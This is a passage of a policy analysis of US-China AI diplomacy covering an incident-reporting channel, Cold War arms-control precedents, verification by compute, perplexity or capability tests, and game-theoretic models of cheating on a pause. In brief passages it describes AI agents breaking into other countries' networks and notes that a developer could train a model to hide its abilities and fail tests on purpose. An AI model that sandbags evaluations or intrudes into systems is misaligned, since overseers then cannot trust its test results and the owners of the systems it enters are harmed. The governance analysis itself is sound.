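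Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. He expects that without clear limits, commanders under pressure will rely on AI recommendations. A rule that a human must be "involved" would not prevent this, because a tired officer who approves every recommendation would still satisfy it.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi also favoured "minimum guardrails" on AI but had not discussed a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

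The dialogue was to meet separately in November. Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reprints an agenda from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. Someone close to the Chinese negotiators had told the account that September was too rushed for details. Yuyuan Tantian wanted the November round to agree on grades of risk, which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what would follow if a government failed to report. Setting consequences for a failure to report would go further than anything American officials have described.

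On 8 October a reporter asked a foreign ministry spokeswoman when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, and she told the reporter to ask the department in charge (Wallstreetcn). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News later gave the date as 27 November and reported that officials were preparing the round within the trade talks (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). It is unclear whether the meeting took place and, if it did, what the two sides decided.

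### How an incident channel would work

If AI agents being tested by an American company got into the control system of a Chinese port, Chinese engineers would find intruders connecting from American addresses. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an incident was not an attack (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

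An American AI company has to report an incident to its own government first. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives the largest developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state emergency office, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law doesn't send these reports to Washington. Chinese rules from 2025 give network operators four hours to report a serious breach, and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. Chinese authorities might therefore learn of a breach within hours but wait two weeks for the explanation. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could act before the federal government and build trust. A shorter reporting deadline would be a good first step.

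Washington must then decide whether the incident is worth a call. Berkowitz (2026) observes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments' published statements don't make clear what kind of incident is covered or what kind of notice would be given. According to VOA, Kyle Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Before the summit, the United States proposed alerts about incidents that threaten national security. But Beijing would take agents sitting quietly in a port's network for preparation for war, even though they had harmed nobody. If the two governments reported every unauthorised login instead, the staff would soon stop reading the reports.

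In a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, the United States and the Soviet Union adopted a better test for when to notify each other. They promised to do so at once after any unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. The test was whether the other side might draw the wrong conclusion, regardless of the damage done. A similar rule for AI would require a country to notify another whenever its AI system had entered a network that the other would defend as its own, whether or not the system had broken anything.

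Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks the channel would also need dedicated technical staff to answer it, perhaps in the existing AI safety institutes. Melanie Sisson of Brookings says that news of an incident affecting the systems that control nuclear weapons, or similarly critical infrastructure, should quickly reach both leaders. She also distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks with AI, though a caller may not yet know which has happened. Bessent and He, the officials who have handled the subject so far, run economic policy and would understand little of a port operator's log files.

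Secrecy is the hardest part. To be believed, the Americans would have to hand over evidence, such as the addresses the agents used and when the company shut them down. They would not want to reveal how the agents got in, because others could use the same method to get in again. The Chinese might not want to confirm which systems the agents had reached. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its survival depends on how well it protects such information.

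A government could also lie. Once states accept a procedure for handling accidents, a state caught hacking can claim that the attack was an accident, and there is usually little evidence of who did what. The best check is whether the victim sees what should happen if the explanation is true. For example, if Washington says that the company will switch off its agents at noon, the intrusion at the port should end by 12:01.

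### The hotline and the navies

The 1963 hotline once worked in a similar way. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, American officials had needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments then agreed to set up a telegraph circuit with teleprinters at each end and a radio backup, but they did not agree on when to use it.

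In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. American carriers sent aircraft towards it, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were going only to help the ship. Soviet ships were shadowing the American fleet, so Moscow had some means of checking. The short message explained a movement that could have looked like an attack, and it revealed nothing secret.

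The hotline helps after something has gone wrong, whereas the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement was meant to make such trouble less common. American and Soviet warships had been following each other so closely that they sometimes collided. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with two Soviet ships in two days. The agreement forbids captains to stage mock attacks on each other's ships and requires them to signal when they manoeuvre nearby. It is legally binding, but it limits no weapons, and the Americans refused a Soviet request for fixed minimum distances between ships. Naval officers reviewed the year's incidents at annual meetings, largely out of public view. They kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when much other cooperation stopped.

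An AI version of the naval agreement could contain a few rules of conduct. Companies would not test hacking agents on machines with a live internet connection, and their agents would carry a mark that a victim could recognise. If the other government asked a company to shut down its agents, the company would do so before disputing the request. Neither country would have to give up a model. The navies had an advantage because each captain could see what the other ship was doing and took orders from a government that had signed. Companies that run agents don't take orders from those governments unless a law requires them to.

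### When Beijing stops answering

China and the United States already have agreements of this sort between their armed forces, including one from 1998 on safety at sea. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China responded by cancelling the meetings under the 1998 agreement and talks between senior commanders, and by suspending cooperation on climate change, drugs and cross-border crime. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the country, and China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart that day. High-level military contacts resumed only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

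Chinese strategists have long argued that safety rules make it easier for American ships and aircraft to operate near China's coast, so Beijing grants contact when relations are good, although American officials want it most when relations are bad. That objection applies less to an AI channel, which does not make patrols safer. But Beijing has suspended cooperation on climate change and drugs, which did not help patrols either. If the agents got into the port during another crisis over Taiwan, Chinese officials might refuse to take the Americans' call.

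China has since returned to the maritime talks. Chinese and US officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, while their presidents were in Shenzhen, and reviewed how well each side had followed the rules for encounters at sea and in the air (Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026)). In September the two governments had also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to China's account, as reported by CBS News.

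### Foundation or ceiling

Some specialists hope such steps will lead to further agreement. Liu Chong of CICIR, a Chinese think tank with links to the state, and several Brookings authors think these steps build the vocabulary and habits that treaties depend on. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but told VOA that even a modest agreement could lay a foundation for later cooperation. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, sees the new working groups as an attempt to make stability outlast the friendship between two presidents.

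Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, suspects that the September results are already close to the most that relations between the two countries will allow. The United States leads in AI and does not want to stop, while China is close enough to believe it can catch up and does not want to accept a permanent second place. McGuire still thinks talks can help each government understand the risks. Chan, who also doubts that a treaty is near, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve the talks. If so, the dialogue could suffer as China catches up.

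The hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to in June 1963 was followed by the Limited Test Ban Treaty that August and the SALT agreements in 1972, which seems to support the hope that hotlines lead to arms control. But negotiations on a test ban had begun years before the hotline, and the Cuban missile crisis had made both governments more willing to agree to either. Washington and Beijing have had a line between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008, but no arms-control treaty has followed. They agreed to talk about AI in 2023, agreed to talk again in May 2026, and agreed that September to do so regularly.

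In the small model, a channel can change what each state believes, but not what it gains by racing. If American and Chinese companies had accidents often and their governments reported them honestly, the state that doubted the danger might raise its estimate of *q*, and each might become more confident that the other would keep a promise. A channel that carried only reassurance would lower estimates of *q* and could weaken restraint that is based on fear.

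If McGuire is right, the two sides will keep meeting without defining an incident, because a definition would oblige each to admit things. If the hopeful view is right, a written definition should appear within a year or so, followed by laws that make companies report incidents early enough for the reports to be useful. Stronger evidence for the hopeful view would be one government reporting an embarrassing failure by one of its own companies before the other government noticed it. After that, the talks would have to cover measures that cost money or slow development. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, suggests that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system.

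The channel's durability may be tested sooner, because the same officials run the AI and trade talks. The US-China tariff truce expires in January 2027, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If the truce lapsed and the AI officials still met on schedule, that would be good evidence against McGuire. If they stopped meeting, the channel would have failed as the maritime talks did in 2022, but over tariffs.

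## Checking that a rival keeps its word

An incident channel depends on trust because neither government can see what the other leaves out of its reports. A limit on what the two countries build would need *verification*, a way for each party to check that the others keep the agreement. Governments have seldom managed to verify limits on any kind of weapon. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes most of the difficulty to the checking itself, because inspections that prove a state is complying may also show an enemy how to attack it.

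### How much a state can afford to show

Coe and Vaynman, two American political scientists, argue that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for arms races, is incomplete because a state can always prove that it isn't cheating by letting its rival inspect whatever it likes. They ask why states refuse to allow such inspections.

In one model of arms control, one state could arm and another watches it. The watcher must see enough to catch cheating quickly, and it needs to see more when the weapon is quick to build or would greatly change the balance of power. But if the watched state shows too much, the watcher may gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. Suppose the watcher must see 60 of its rival's 100 military sites before it will believe that none holds a banned weapon, and the rival thinks that showing more than 40 would invite an attack. No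 number of sites satisfies both, so they make no agreement, even though both would prefer one to an arms race.

If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Inspectors with unlimited access would notice cheating as soon as it began, and the other state could then respond as it would have without an agreement. Neither state would be militarily worse off, and both would have saved money in the meantime. Coe and Vaynman show that similar results hold when both states can arm.

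Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case of inspections threatening a state's security. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who questioned its staff would have learned how to reach him. The United States took his refusals as a sign that he still had weapons, and invaded in 2003. A common explanation for the refusals is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons, but Coe and Vaynman cite research that found no evidence for this. Their claim that full inspections would have prevented the war is more doubtful, because the United States had wanted Saddam gone for years.

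### Missiles that inspectors could count

In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles of intermediate range. Satellites had been enough to check earlier limits on missiles in fixed silos, but the INF missiles were smaller and their launchers could move at night.

During the first talks, from 1980 to 1983, Washington proposed inspections at any time and at any site connected with missiles. The Soviets refused because they expected the inspectors to study their other weapons. American officials then realised that the same rule would let Soviet inspectors into factories that held radar and stealth secrets, and concluded that they could not accept their own proposal.

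In the second round, from 1985, the Americans asked for access to only one missile factory. They also devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without showing how the permitted ones worked. Soviet leaders decided that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The Americans knew the Soviets could still conceal some violations but judged the risk acceptable.

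Inspection procedures had improved, but Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power in 1985 and wanted better relations. Still, the negotiators were arguing about inspections after they had settled the other terms, which supports Coe and Vaynman's view that the procedures mattered. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of fielding a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

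### Things that look the same from outside

Some technology is *dual use*, meaning that the same knowledge or equipment serves both peaceful and harmful ends. It is harder to check because inspectors must look more closely to tell one use from the other. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies could hardly miss a ship that took years to build. They failed to limit air forces, because a factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers. Allied inspectors had closely supervised German aviation after the First World War, but Britain would not accept similar inspections. Its Admiralty feared they would show foreigners how far British stocks of war material had dwindled.

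A large AI data centre is about as hard to hide as a battleship, since it may use as much electricity as a city. But chips used to train a forbidden model look the same as chips used to answer customers' questions. To tell them apart, an inspector needs access to machines that may also hold customers' records, an army's files and training methods that a company spent billions of dollars developing. Even an inspector who came only to count chips might learn how the building's security works, as Bucknall and colleagues point out. The finished model is also a file that someone can copy and run elsewhere.

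Hacking tools are much harder to check. Coe and Vaynman contrast them with warships, which are large and easy to tell from civilian vessels. A program that finds flaws in a power grid's software is as useful to a saboteur as to the grid's own engineers, and it fits on a laptop, so inspectors would have to search almost every computer a government owns. The tool may also be worthless once a rival has seen it, as may secret access to that rival's network.

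The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, partly because vaccines and weapons need the same equipment. A laboratory team growing a banned virus could also clean up before visitors arrived, so inspectors would need to take samples and read records at short notice. These inspections could reveal which diseases an army cannot protect its soldiers against.

Nuclear plants are easier to monitor than AI because they are large, few and mostly separate from other military work. Governments still restrict what inspectors see. The 2015 agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a warhead. Coe and Vaynman think inspections of those bases could have given the United States targets for a later attack.

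One proposal is a neutral inspector that could see everything but would report only whether a state had complied. Both states would have to trust it to keep out their rival's spies, which the UN weapons inspection teams in Iraq failed to do. The sensor at the Soviet missile factory is a better model for AI because it checked one thing and revealed almost nothing else.

### How many inspections are enough

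Inspectors can deter cheating without being certain to catch it. Suppose that, compared with keeping its word, a government gains 10 if it cheats undetected and loses 5 if it is caught. If *d* is the probability of detection, the average gain from cheating is 10(1 − *d*) − 5*d*, or 10 − 15*d*. This falls to zero when *d* is 2/3, so inspectors need at least a two-in-three chance of catching the government to deter it.

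Suppose also that each inspection has a 0.2 probability of finding the cheating and a 0.8 probability of missing it. Four inspections all miss it with probability 0.8⁴, or 0.41, so together they catch it 59 per cent of the time. Five catch it 67.2 per cent of the time, which is just enough.

If the secret weapon were worth 100 instead of 10, the chance of detection would have to reach 95 per cent, which would take 14 inspections. If the gain stayed at 10 but the technology were so easily mistaken for civilian work that each visit had only a 5 per cent chance of catching cheating, it would take 22 inspections. Both figures assume that each visit has an independent chance of catching cheating. More visits won't help if inspectors never enter the building that houses the secret programme.

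Inspectors must also detect cheating before *breakout*, the point at which the cheating state's lead is too large for the others to counter. Suppose a secret programme takes 12 months to reach breakout and the other side needs two months to respond. The five inspections must then fit into the first ten months, or one every two months. If the programme takes only six months, they must fit into the first four, or one every 24 days. If it takes two months, inspections cannot help, because the other side would have to start responding the day the programme began.

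### Why the warning gets shorter

Each month of a pause in AI development would reduce the warning a country had if its rival cheated, even if both had complied until then. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one six months ahead of the other, that stop improving their AI but continue safety research. If the follower cheats, it needs 12 months to catch up, because at first it makes about 81 per cent of its progress by learning from the leader's work, and it has less left to learn as it gets closer.

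Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more chips and catches up sooner, even though the gap between the two countries' AI has not changed.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, then asks how much monitoring the two countries would pay for. Each values the pause at 2.5 and an open race at 1. A country that secretly breaks the pause gets 3.2 if the other does not find out in time, and 1 if it does, because the race resumes. Cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 if it succeeds and loses it 1.5 if it is caught in time, so a 32 per cent chance of discovery is enough to deter it. Monitoring must provide that chance before the follower catches up, and faster discovery costs more.

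| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Average time in which monitors must be able to find it | What the pause is worth after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 months | 0.70 |

Both countries would rather race once the pause is worth less than 1, which in the example happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it means no agreement starts. If compute doubles every three months, or if the leader needs two months to restart its own programme, the agreement lasts only 10.9 months. Rivals have less warning when they are more evenly matched. A follower with as much compute as the leader could close the six-month gap in 4.4 months, and at the original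 monitoring cost an agreement between them would never be worth signing.

Gan applies the test to a plan from the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, under which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040. Five years is far longer than any of these agreements lasts, so the plan would need much cheaper monitoring or other ways to extend the warning.

Gan chose the values of 2.5, 3.2 and 1 for illustration, so the 18.9 months is not a forecast. The finding that warning time shrinks as long as compute grows is more reliable. In the example, if the leader restarted on schedule after three years, it would still be the first to build an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A breakout would therefore help the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance in a war. The only drawback of monitoring in the example is the resources it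 uses. If monitoring also exposed military secrets, as Coe and Vaynman expect, countries would agree to less of it, and a pause would end sooner.

The model assumes that the leader would resume racing if it caught the follower cheating. If a race carried an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, as in Gan's starting scenario, the leader would at first rather fall behind than race, and the follower would know it. Safety research makes a race less dangerous over time, so the threat to resume racing becomes believable after about six months, and the agreement can then hold until month 10.4.

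Safety research can also prolong the pause. If the follower matches the leader's safety research and lets the leader check it, the agreement lasts 25.5 months. In the small model of two states, research that made racing less dangerous could weaken restraint. Gan avoids this problem because the follower does the extra research only while both countries comply, so it makes the pause safer without making the race less dangerous.

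### What an agreement would count

Governments already use training compute to decide which AI systems need special attention. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), South Korean law and a Chinese standards body both use a marker near 10²⁶ FLOP, and a bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress proposes a similar one. The Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, proposes an international reference band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP for systems that are also much more capable than earlier ones.

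Compute is useful for verification because inspectors can estimate it without seeing the model, even before the model exists. An H100, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, 10,000 of them would take nearly eight months to perform 10²⁶ operations. A developer can hardly hide that many chips for that long.

Compute becomes a less reliable measure over time as developers find ways to do more with less. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a company could match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today with a ninth of the compute in two years, which is well below the band. The Strategic Foresight Group wants governments to review the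 band as methods improve, but two rivals would have to agree on every revision.

A limit on tested abilities would not have this problem, because it would apply to a model that can help someone make a dangerous virus no matter how many chips trained it. Both countries have also begun to accept testing models before release. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before release. The Shanghai AI Lab requires tests for extreme risks.

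But a model can be tested only once it exists, and Scher and colleagues, who would prefer to limit abilities, point out that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. Failing a test on purpose is also easy. Under a limit, companies would want low scores instead of the usual high ones, and a developer could train a model to hide what it can do.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring how far AI exceeds human ability with *perplexity*, an idea of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a better model scores lower. A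 model that typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

Unlike compute, perplexity reflects better methods, because a model that predicts text better scores better however it was built. Checking it could also reveal very little else about the model. An inspector could run a sealed model on a secret text and record only one number, much as the sensor at the Soviet factory did.

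Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks, can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into networks without making it better at predicting text. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore keep improving its model's hacking ability.

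Kaplan's objections are strong enough to rule out perplexity as the only measure. It would be especially easy to game under a limit, because a developer would only have to make the model predict worse during the test. Compute is the hardest of the three measures to falsify, since a company cannot pretend to own fewer chips once inspectors have counted them. As the Strategic Foresight Group's pairing of compute and tests suggests, it makes sense to use compute to decide which projects to inspect, and tests to decide what a developer may do with the resulting model.

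### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues have written the fullest proposal for limits of this kind, a draft agreement set out article by article with commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation whose leaders expect superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone. The agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would run it together, and either could veto the decisions of its technical staff.

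| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed without a report |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs the approval of American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Running a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only in a declared and monitored building |

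The ban proposed by Scher and colleagues starts at a hundredth of the lower end of the band that the Strategic Foresight Group uses to mark systems that deserve extra scrutiny. The limit is that low because Scher and colleagues want to stop progress before it becomes dangerous and do not know where danger starts. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit.

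Governments would have 120 days to find all large groups of chips, move them into declared buildings and register them. They would update the register every 90 days, give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and destroy chips, even broken ones, only under supervision. Intelligence agencies would search for undeclared chips using sales records, electricity use and informers. Inspectors would read the code and data for medium-sized training runs but could not take storage devices out of the building. They would also check that developers used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest secret research.

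Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a cheat with only one unmonitored group of this size would make slow progress. But if the compute needed for a given ability kept falling threefold each year, four years later the same 16 chips could match a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today in about nine days. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that makes AI training more efficient. They acknowledge that such a ban is controversial and normally a bad idea.

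The research ban is the hardest part to check. Chips come from a few manufacturers and fill large buildings, but a researcher with a better training method may need only a notebook. The draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and spies, and on the fact that few people, perhaps only tens of thousands, have the necessary skills. A government that wanted to cheat could hide a few dozen of them much more easily than a data centre.

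The treaty's purpose also makes checking harder. Coe and Vaynman observe that holding a country to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than holding it to none, because one hidden bomb matters far more when nobody else has any. The INF negotiators could accept that a few missiles might escape notice. The treaty Scher and colleagues propose has to prevent even one secret superintelligence, so its inspectors would need to see nearly everything.

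They accept that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its technological lead. To limit the leaks, the draft would bar companies from using their newest methods in the training runs that inspectors examined, and governments would try to keep AI chips apart from other computers. But the same data centres would still run existing models for companies and perhaps armies. Inspectors would need continuing access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-proof devices that could report what each chip was doing.

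Scher and colleagues also admit that leaving the chips in place makes a quick breakout easier. If governments dismantled chips and factories, a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using current AI. Gan's results suggest that this choice matters more the longer the pause lasts, especially if factories keep adding chips.

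The ban on training also does little about models that already exist. This is the draft's most serious weakness today, and it gets worse with each new release. Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards they would have to control its use as well. The agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 ran on finished models, which the ban would leave in use.

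No government has proposed a treaty like this, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for it does not exist. They suggest starting with smaller steps, such as exchanging information.

### Building the tools together

Rivals can work on verification before they agree on any limit. Bucknall and colleagues compared four kinds of joint research on AI safety by asking whether each would make AI more powerful, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm. They judged verification methods and shared procedures safer than shared infrastructure and joint model testing.

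Methods for proving how much compute a training run used are unlikely to make the resulting model any better. They can also be limited to confirming what a country has already declared. The main danger is that designing devices for chips may require detailed knowledge of each country's hardware. A partner could also hide a flaw in the system that would let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to look for flaws in them.

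Shared procedures carry even less risk, because they mostly contain what both sides already know. Examples include common standards for reporting AI incidents, which the American and Chinese governments need anyway for their new channel. Procedures can still become political, since governments and companies often try to shape international standards to suit themselves.

Shared infrastructure, such as a joint computing centre, is risky because a partner could use it to build more powerful systems. Joint testing can give away methods for getting the best performance out of a model. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers, which made both tests and products better. Tests for false or biased answers carry less risk because partners can write them without sharing secrets.

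These are judgements about relative risk, and Bucknall and colleagues did not estimate how useful each kind of research would be. The Cold War offers an encouraging precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed for years about how to measure the explosions. In 1988 scientists from each country used their own instruments to measure a blast at the other's test site. The two governments agreed on new rules for checking the limit and ratified the treaty in 1990.

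## Enforcement, rivalry and third parties

Even if inspectors caught every government that cheated, there would be no world police force to stop them. A cheating government's rival would have to punish it, usually by giving up its own restraint. That threat works only on a government that expects to keep needing its rival's cooperation.

### The threat to stop cooperating

Suppose the two states in the small model choose again every year, and we ignore the risk of catastrophe. Each gets 3 a year while both restrain themselves. If one cheats, it gets 4 that year, and then both race in every later year and get 2 a year. The cheater therefore gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in each year after that. If it values each year at a fraction *δ* of the year before, its later losses add up to *δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ + … = *δ*/(1 − *δ*). These losses equal the gain of 1 when *δ* is one half, so the threat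 of a permanent race deters cheating only if a state values next year at least half as much as this year.

Most governments care about next year almost as much as this one, and a state that cheats benefits only until the other side responds, so the threat of retaliation is often enough to deter cheating. After Washington and Moscow banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, each could detect the other's tests and answer with its own, as Fearon explains in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998).

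A decisive AI lead would end the repeated game, because the leading state would no longer need its rival's restraint and a rival that raced in response would be too late. Suppose cheating has a probability *w* of producing such a lead, which gives the cheat a payoff of 4 in every later year. Restraint is then worthwhile only if *δ*(1 − *w*) is at least one half. A state with a *δ* of 0.9 will cheat if it thinks *w* is above 44 per cent. If *w* is 50 per cent or more, no state is patient enough to hold back.

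*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds the danger of catastrophe to a similar calculation. It sets the value of keeping the agreement at 1 and the value of a catastrophe at 0. If winning the race is worth 2, losing it is worth 0, and racing carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, the first state to break the agreement gains when its chance of winning, barring catastrophe, is above 62.5 per cent. If the other side responds at once, that chance is close to 50 per cent, and breaking the agreement is worth only 0.8.

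Danger can also partly replace punishment as a deterrent. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI, and suggests that the results might also apply to the United States and China. The further the leading AI gets ahead of safety research, the more likely a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The firms race when this danger is low, slow down without a treaty when it is high, and may do either in between. Fear of a future race can also lead each firm to hold back now, though less easily if firms can hide their progress for a while.

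When the firms in this model slow down, the leader waits for the follower to catch up. An American government that did the same would have to let China close the gap.

### Holding out for better terms

Caring about the future can also delay agreement. States must choose an agreement before they can enforce one, and Fearon shows that they bargain harder when they care more about the future. Suppose two rivals could share a benefit of 1 a year, split either 60:40 or 40:60, and each loses 0.1 a year while they argue. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give in. If they discount the future by 10 per cent a year, his formula gives an average wait of 0.2/(0.1 × (1 + 0.2 − 0.2)), or two years. If they discount it by only 5 per cent, the average wait is four years. Fear shortens the wait because it makes delay worse for both. If each lost 0.6 a year instead of 0.1, the average wait at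 the 10 per cent rate would fall from two years to one.

Fearon's example of holding out is the early Cold War. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that "the Soviet Bloc economy cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". He knew the arms race was expensive but expected the Soviet Union to give in first. The two countries did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

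An American president who believes his country leads in AI by a year could reason as Dulles did, and a Chinese leader who expects to close the gap could also choose to wait. They can't both be right about who gains from waiting, but each may turn down a fair deal today.

Such haggling does not show that enforcement is unimportant, because governments seldom bargain seriously over a deal they expect to collapse, so the negotiations that historians can study are mostly about enforceable ones. Fearon suggests asking whether leaders feel they are losing a good agreement because they cannot enforce it, and whether they are trying to improve the means of checking compliance. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists have urged Washington to support international work on tools for slowing AI development. In the texts they published in September 2026, the two governments promise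 talks and an incident channel, but no such work. This suggests that neither government yet wants a limit badly enough for enforcement to be the main obstacle.

### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

A state may also judge a deal by what its rival gets. One way to model this is to subtract *ψ* times the rival's gain from the state's own gain, where *ψ* is 0 for a state that cares only about its own gain and 1 for a state that minds its rival's gain as much as it welcomes its own. Suppose an AI agreement is worth 3 to the United States and 5 to China. At *ψ* = 0.6, its value to the United States is 3 − 0.6 × 5, or 0. At any higher *ψ*, the United States would refuse the deal even though it would leave both countries better off.

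Such a state is also harder to deter from cheating, because it values the harm to its rival as well as its own gain. In the small model, where the victim of cheating gets 1, the value a state must put on the next round to be deterred rises from one half to (1 + 2*ψ*)/(2 + *ψ*).

| *ψ* | Value of the deal to the state that gains 3 | Least value it must put on the next round, compared with this one |
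|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 85% |
| 1 | −2 | 100% |

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply the formula to the AI race, with AI capability in place of gains. A country that slows down to make its AI safer loses ground to its rival, so they expect both to cut safety to the lowest level they can accept. This is a reasonable account of a race in which each country decides alone, but it leaves out the punishments and payments that an agreement could add.

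Nobody has measured *ψ* for Washington or Beijing, and Grieco, Powell and Snidal disagree in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* about how often concern over relative gains blocks cooperation. Fearon re-examined trade disputes between the United States and Europe and found little sign that either feared military threats or extortion by the other. Both sides were mostly bargaining for a better deal.

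He thinks relative gains block an agreement only if the rival can't promise not to use its gains for coercion later and the two can't divide the gains in a way that preserves the balance of power. In the example, China could transfer benefits worth 1 to the United States. Each would then gain 4, and both would accept at any *ψ* below 1. Such a transfer is harder to arrange in AI than in trade, because the same computing power can improve a shop's chatbot or an army's hacking tools.

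### Chips

When the United States refuses to sell chips to China, it gives up money to deny its rival a larger gain. By the formula, this makes sense if *ψ* is greater than the American gain from the sale divided by the Chinese gain. If a sale is worth 1 to the United States and 4 to China, refusing makes sense when *ψ* is above 0.25.

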